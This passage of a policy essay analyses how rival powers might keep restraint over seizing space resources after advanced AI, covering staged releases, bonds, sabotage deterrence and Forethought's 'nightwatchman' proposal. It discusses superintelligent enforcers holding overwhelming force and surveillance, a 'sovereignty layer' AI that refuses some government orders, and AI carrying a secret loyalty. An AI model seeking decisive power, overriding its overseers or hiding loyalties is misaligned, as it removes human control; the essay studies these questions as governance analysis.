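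Suppose two powers release a fraction x of the remaining resources each period and split it equally. A cheat takes the whole of the current release, and the other power then shuts it out of all later ones. The cheat gains half of one release and loses half of every release after it. Each release is 1−x times as large as the one before and counts for δ times as much, so the power holds back if

δ(1−x) ≥ ½

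| Share of the remainder in each release | Lowest δ per release that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 |
| 10% | 0.556 |
| 25% | 0.667 |
| 40% | 0.833 |
| 50% | 1 |

This is a large improvement, because the other power now withholds the prize itself, so the punishment doesn't depend on trade. The loot still lasts forever, but so would the shares that the cheat gives up.

The releases can't have a planned end, though, or the agreement will unravel from the last one. If each release is 10% of what remains, only a ten-billionth of the Sun's output is left after 219 releases. At that point, the threat of losing ordinary trade is enough to protect the rest. With one release per century, that takes almost 22,000 years.

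The bigger problem is the assumption that a cheat can take only the current release. A mining company without self-replicating machines might have to stop there, but a colony that copies itself can keep growing. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considered a colony that starts at a million tonnes and has to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, which is about 47 doublings, none of which needs further permission. If one launch can take everything, the first breach is as profitable as the last would have been, and dividing the prize into steps achieves nothing.

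Small releases might even supply the cheat's equipment. A power that lawfully held 1% of a complete swarm, and could double it every eight months, could complete it in less than four and a half years. But its rivals would have lawful swarms too, so they could respond in weeks instead of starting from one square kilometre of panels.

The steps should therefore limit what the machines can do as well as how much each power may hold. A first stage might allow asteroid mining, under inspection, with equipment that can't copy itself. This keeps each breach small only as long as nobody can secretly build self-copying machines.

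### Dividing the resources in advance

A power that is sure of a good share later has less reason to take one now. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes a division of space. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, summarises the plan, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The superintelligent systems then help governments plan humanity's future in space. The forecasters moved this part out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put policymakers off.

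*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes the most detailed objection. By its account, the plan gives people claims to space resources that they can sell, perhaps after a waiting period, so those who were rich when advanced AI arrived can permanently buy other people's galaxies. It compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. Inequality in galaxies might also matter more than inequality in luxuries, because a thousand galaxies could support a thousand times as many years of life as one.

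The critic's most important point for the test is that if present wealth determines future holdings, everyone has an incentive to grab as much as possible before the division and to oppose any safety measure that delays them. The scenario tries to address this danger by reserving 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic doubts that this would help, since people can fake altruism for a reward, and suggests making the shares impossible to sell.

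*On owning galaxies* disputes the premise that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. If they don't, a certificate of ownership for a galaxy is worthless, and a power would be foolish to give up grabbing resources in exchange for one.

Even a believable division can't always remove the temptation to move first. If only A could take 74% by moving first, an agreement could promise A 74%. But if either power could take 74% by moving first, the agreement would have to promise them 148% in total. If moral trade added 60% to what each achieved, each would need only about 46%, which is feasible. Without gains on that scale, no division of the Sun would satisfy both.

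A staged version of the scenario has also been suggested, with 10% of resources distributed at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The widening gaps weaken the incentive to wait. To a power with a yearly δ of 0.999, the second release initially has 90% of the weight of the first and the third has 37%, so together they are worth waiting for. Once the second arrives, the third is still 900 years away and has only 41% of the second's weight. If the gaps kept growing tenfold, later releases would add almost nothing, and the power would take the whole of the second.

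#### Shares between powers whose strength is changing

The powers may not stay equal while they wait. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. Over ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one grows ninefold. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* described a similar result under faster-than-exponential growth, where an actor that has more than half of all resources and doesn't trade can take an ever larger fraction of world output.

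A country that expected to fall this far behind might grab resources early, like the declining state in Fearon's model, and a promise of a larger share wouldn't reassure it.

Launch capacity might shift the balance even sooner. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduced a podcast discussion of why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The podcast also covers whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space. A country that feared being locked out would put little trust in a promise about the year 3000.

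The powers could respond by keeping their strength in balance, as they do in *AI 2040* by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. That means controlling a large part of every economy for as long as the wait lasts. Or they could deliver the shares early, with each power stationing a guard over its own half of the resources and promising not to use them yet. Defence dominance would then protect even the weaker power's share, so no power would need to trust a rival's future generosity.

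However, early delivery defeats most of the purpose of a long reflection. A power that already holds half of the stars can stop deliberating whenever it likes, and the others can do nothing about how it uses those stars.

### Responding faster

*AI 2040* proposes an agreement designed to expose cheating before the cheater benefits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China first locate existing AI chips from customer records and by looking for large data centres, then move them to sites where each side can inspect the other's work. Auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the same places. The agreement could work without finding every chip, because the forecasters estimate that it would account for 98.5% of them and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

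Inspectors could treat rockets the same way while launch sites are few and payloads have to leave from Earth, checking each cargo for machines able to copy themselves. But inspection is weaker in space because a machine they missed could multiply. If a country hid 1.5% of its chips, it would still have only that 1.5% a year later unless it could make more. A self-replicating machine could make everything it needed out of asteroids.

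The powers could respond to a breach faster by keeping their own machines ready and launching them automatically once inspectors confirmed the breach. If the machines doubled every eight months and a rival launched one day after the cheat, the cheat would end up with 50.07% of the Sun. If cooperation added 5% to each power's final holdings, the prospect of losing that gain would easily deter a launch. If the only penalty were lost trade, the extra 0.07 percentage points would still be worth about 14 million times the loss from an embargo.

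With automatic matching, a false alarm is disastrous because it triggers a response that ends the restraint the agreement exists to protect. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each year would probably get through a century without one. Over 10,000 years, there is a 63% chance of at least one. A human check before launch would reduce this risk, but it would add to the delay and give a cheat time to argue.

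A bond is another way to make the response immediate. Each power would hand over assets in advance, and the others would keep them if it cheated. If the assets yield b per period, the condition becomes

φR − δ^T·sR ≤ δ^k·(L + b)

Bonds work well for ordinary treaties because the other parties already hold the money and don't have to organise an embargo, but here they are far too small. To offset the 24-percentage-point gain from a year's head start, the bond would have to yield 240 million times as much as the power's present economy.

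Only resources in space are large enough to serve as a bond for a promise about space, and someone would have to hold them. Under defence dominance, the holder could keep the bond even if the power that posted it honoured its promise, so the powers would need to trust the holder more than they trusted each other.

### Sabotage while rivals are still vulnerable

The punishment can be much harsher if it comes before the cheat can defend itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this kind of deterrence for AI. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through advanced AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, and might start with covert cyberattacks and strike the data centres if those failed. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual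 Assured AI Malfunction. *AI 2040* contains a related arrangement, in which either country can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts the loss of its own.

In space, the equivalent targets would be launch sites, control software and the first few collectors. Forethought's podcast discusses how rivals could fight back against a country that dominated launches, using jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites.

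The threat lasts only while the swarm is weak, so powers that wanted to rely on it would have to stay vulnerable on purpose, perhaps by banning armed or self-sufficient bases away from Earth. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002.

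Mutual vulnerability is dangerous in itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that the plan explains how each country could wreck the other's economy but gives no procedure for settling disputes short of that. The critic asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since the two presidents in the scenario bargain, threaten and yell at each other when their governments disagree about a new training method.

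A country might also use the weapon when nobody has broken any rule. Suppose two countries have economies of 100 each, and mutual sabotage would reduce one to 80 and the other to 60. The first would lose a fifth of its economy but become a third larger than its rival. If it cared mainly about relative strength, it might start the exchange. An unstable leader might start it for no good reason. The critic expects governments to foresee this and refuse to sign.

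One of the scenario's authors replied that the two countries could work out disputes case by case, and that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be much better than the present situation. The author also invited critics to suggest a better procedure. This is a fair argument for preferring the plan to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that either country would sign.

The critic's point about signals may matter most for space. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. Danger from AI has no such signal, and experts would disagree about whether it had arrived. A grab in space could fall between the two, because a large launch is easy to see but a swarm disguised as a mining operation isn't.

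Rare breaches also make mistaken strikes more likely than justified ones. Suppose a power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors catch 99% of breaches but raise a false alarm in 1% of years without a breach. If the others struck after every alarm, about ten of every eleven strikes would hit a power that had kept its promise, and that power might have nuclear weapons.

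So the powers would want to confirm an alarm before responding, and to begin with something reversible, such as jamming. They have some time for this while the swarm is young, but the faster it doubles, the more pressure they are under to attack on weak evidence.

### An enforcer on every probe

If punishment after a breach would be too weak or, between galaxies, too late, the remaining option is to prevent the breach. In August 2026, Forethought set out a proposal that appears briefly in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of universal rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

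The nightwatchman would keep a decisive advantage over everyone in the colony that the probe founded. It would watch industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent systems to keep anything from becoming able to overpower it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against racing. It would also have to prevent the theft of resources, the destruction of the universe and the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts between distant stars, and it might collect taxes for public goods.

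Very slow probes, and probes that carry no self-replicating technology, could go without a nightwatchman because, as Forethought notes, they pose no threat. The nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race or trigger a catastrophe, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived later. Nobody yet knows what capabilities would make a probe that dangerous.

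Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

The system also has to be almost perfectly reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. With 20 billion galaxies and a million settled systems in each, every nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be below 1 in 20 million billion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could achieve this, but admits that nobody can do it today.

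#### Forethought's own doubts

The first risk is lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to amend could stop moral progress forever, while bad actors would find loopholes in one that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to amend. Forethought proposes settling the final version only after careful reflection, so the proposal itself depends on a period of restraint.

All the enforcers might also share a flaw. If they were identical, one bug could affect every settled star system at once. Different designs would limit the damage but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. A single design would then have a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%, although usually only a tenth of the systems would be affected.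 Ten designs are probably better for preventing theft, but one is better for preventing the destruction of the universe, since a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause it.

The surveillance would also have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that some people would value such a future less, and says that no present government should have this power. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had cut the galaxies off from one another, though they could not prevent suffering after that. Forethought supports the idea only if there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce just the narrow code, and would probably oppose it otherwise.

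#### Equals, or one authority in many places?

The nightwatchmen would have no central headquarters, and colonies could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. If several powers wrote the code together and each inspected the design, the system might resemble a treaty that is carried out automatically.

But the colonies wouldn't enforce anything on each other. In every star system, one agent would have overwhelming force, all such agents would apply the same code, and nobody could leave. Any change the recognised authorities made to the code would apply everywhere. Together, the agents would form a single distributed authority, even if its remit is narrow. The powers would be equals only when they decided what it should enforce. People who share Hanson's fear of a small group with a veto should worry about who gets to amend the code.

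The proposal also leaves the powers to police the first launch themselves. A nightwatchman can control only the colony it travels with, and a power that meant to break the restraint agreement would launch a colony without one. The other powers would still have to stop that colony before it left the solar system.

They could try to solve that by putting enforcers in charge of industry at home before anyone could make a grab. In *AI 2040*, governments do part of this around 2040, when they hand what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems that they are very sure share human aims. Presidents still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse an order to launch a nuclear attack for no reason. A similar system could refuse to launch an illegal probe. Each power would then need to keep its promise only until the handover was complete, instead of for thousands of years. But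 it would need to be certain that its rivals had handed over everything and that nobody had given the AI a secret loyalty.

### What space law could add

The Outer Space Treaty offers a starting point. It forbids countries to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to supervise those companies, a duty that launch inspections could build on. The Federation of American Scientists' *ASTRA* predicts that supervision and liability will become more demanding as more companies operate in space.

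The treaty doesn't settle whether a company may keep what it digs up. A 2015 law allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but the United States disclaims sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States launched in 2020, likewise state that extraction isn't inherently national appropriation.

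Letting miners own the ore they extract but not the asteroid makes sense for a small mine. It offers little protection against a swarm of solar collectors, whose owner could capture most of the Sun's light without claiming to own the Sun. Once the owner had turned Mercury into collectors, there would be no planet left for the rule to protect.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests several kinds of limit, including outright bans on using certain types or quantities of resources, a requirement for multilateral approval, non-binding agreements, and informal norms. Some could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might easily accept a conditional limit now, since most of them think it will never apply.

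The condition has to apply early enough to matter. If the space economy doubled every eight months, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in under four and a half years. MacAskill thinks governments may have only a few years between realising that widespread settlement is coming and seeing it happen. Treaty negotiations can take longer, so the inspections and penalties would have to be ready beforehand.

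He also proposes adding small clauses to new laws and treaties while few people care about them. One would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another would allow such travel only after inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. These clauses would establish in advance what counts as a breach, so the others could respond without first arguing for months about whether anyone had broken a rule. They wouldn't make a grab less profitable, however. If nobody agrees on rules, MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely.

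MacAskill would make new commitments explicitly temporary, with a clause requiring governments to renew them after, say, 20 years. The period could depend on how much computation had taken place, since a lot might happen in 20 years of advanced AI. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

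Intelsat's members could safely wait for better terms because nobody could permanently capture global communications while they negotiated. An expiry date is more dangerous once a power can seize resources irreversibly, since the strongest party may prefer to let the agreement lapse. A temporary agreement on space should therefore specify what happens if the talks fail. A power that wants to expand has to offer the others better terms if the ban on claims continues until the parties agree on something else, but only has to wait if the ban expires.
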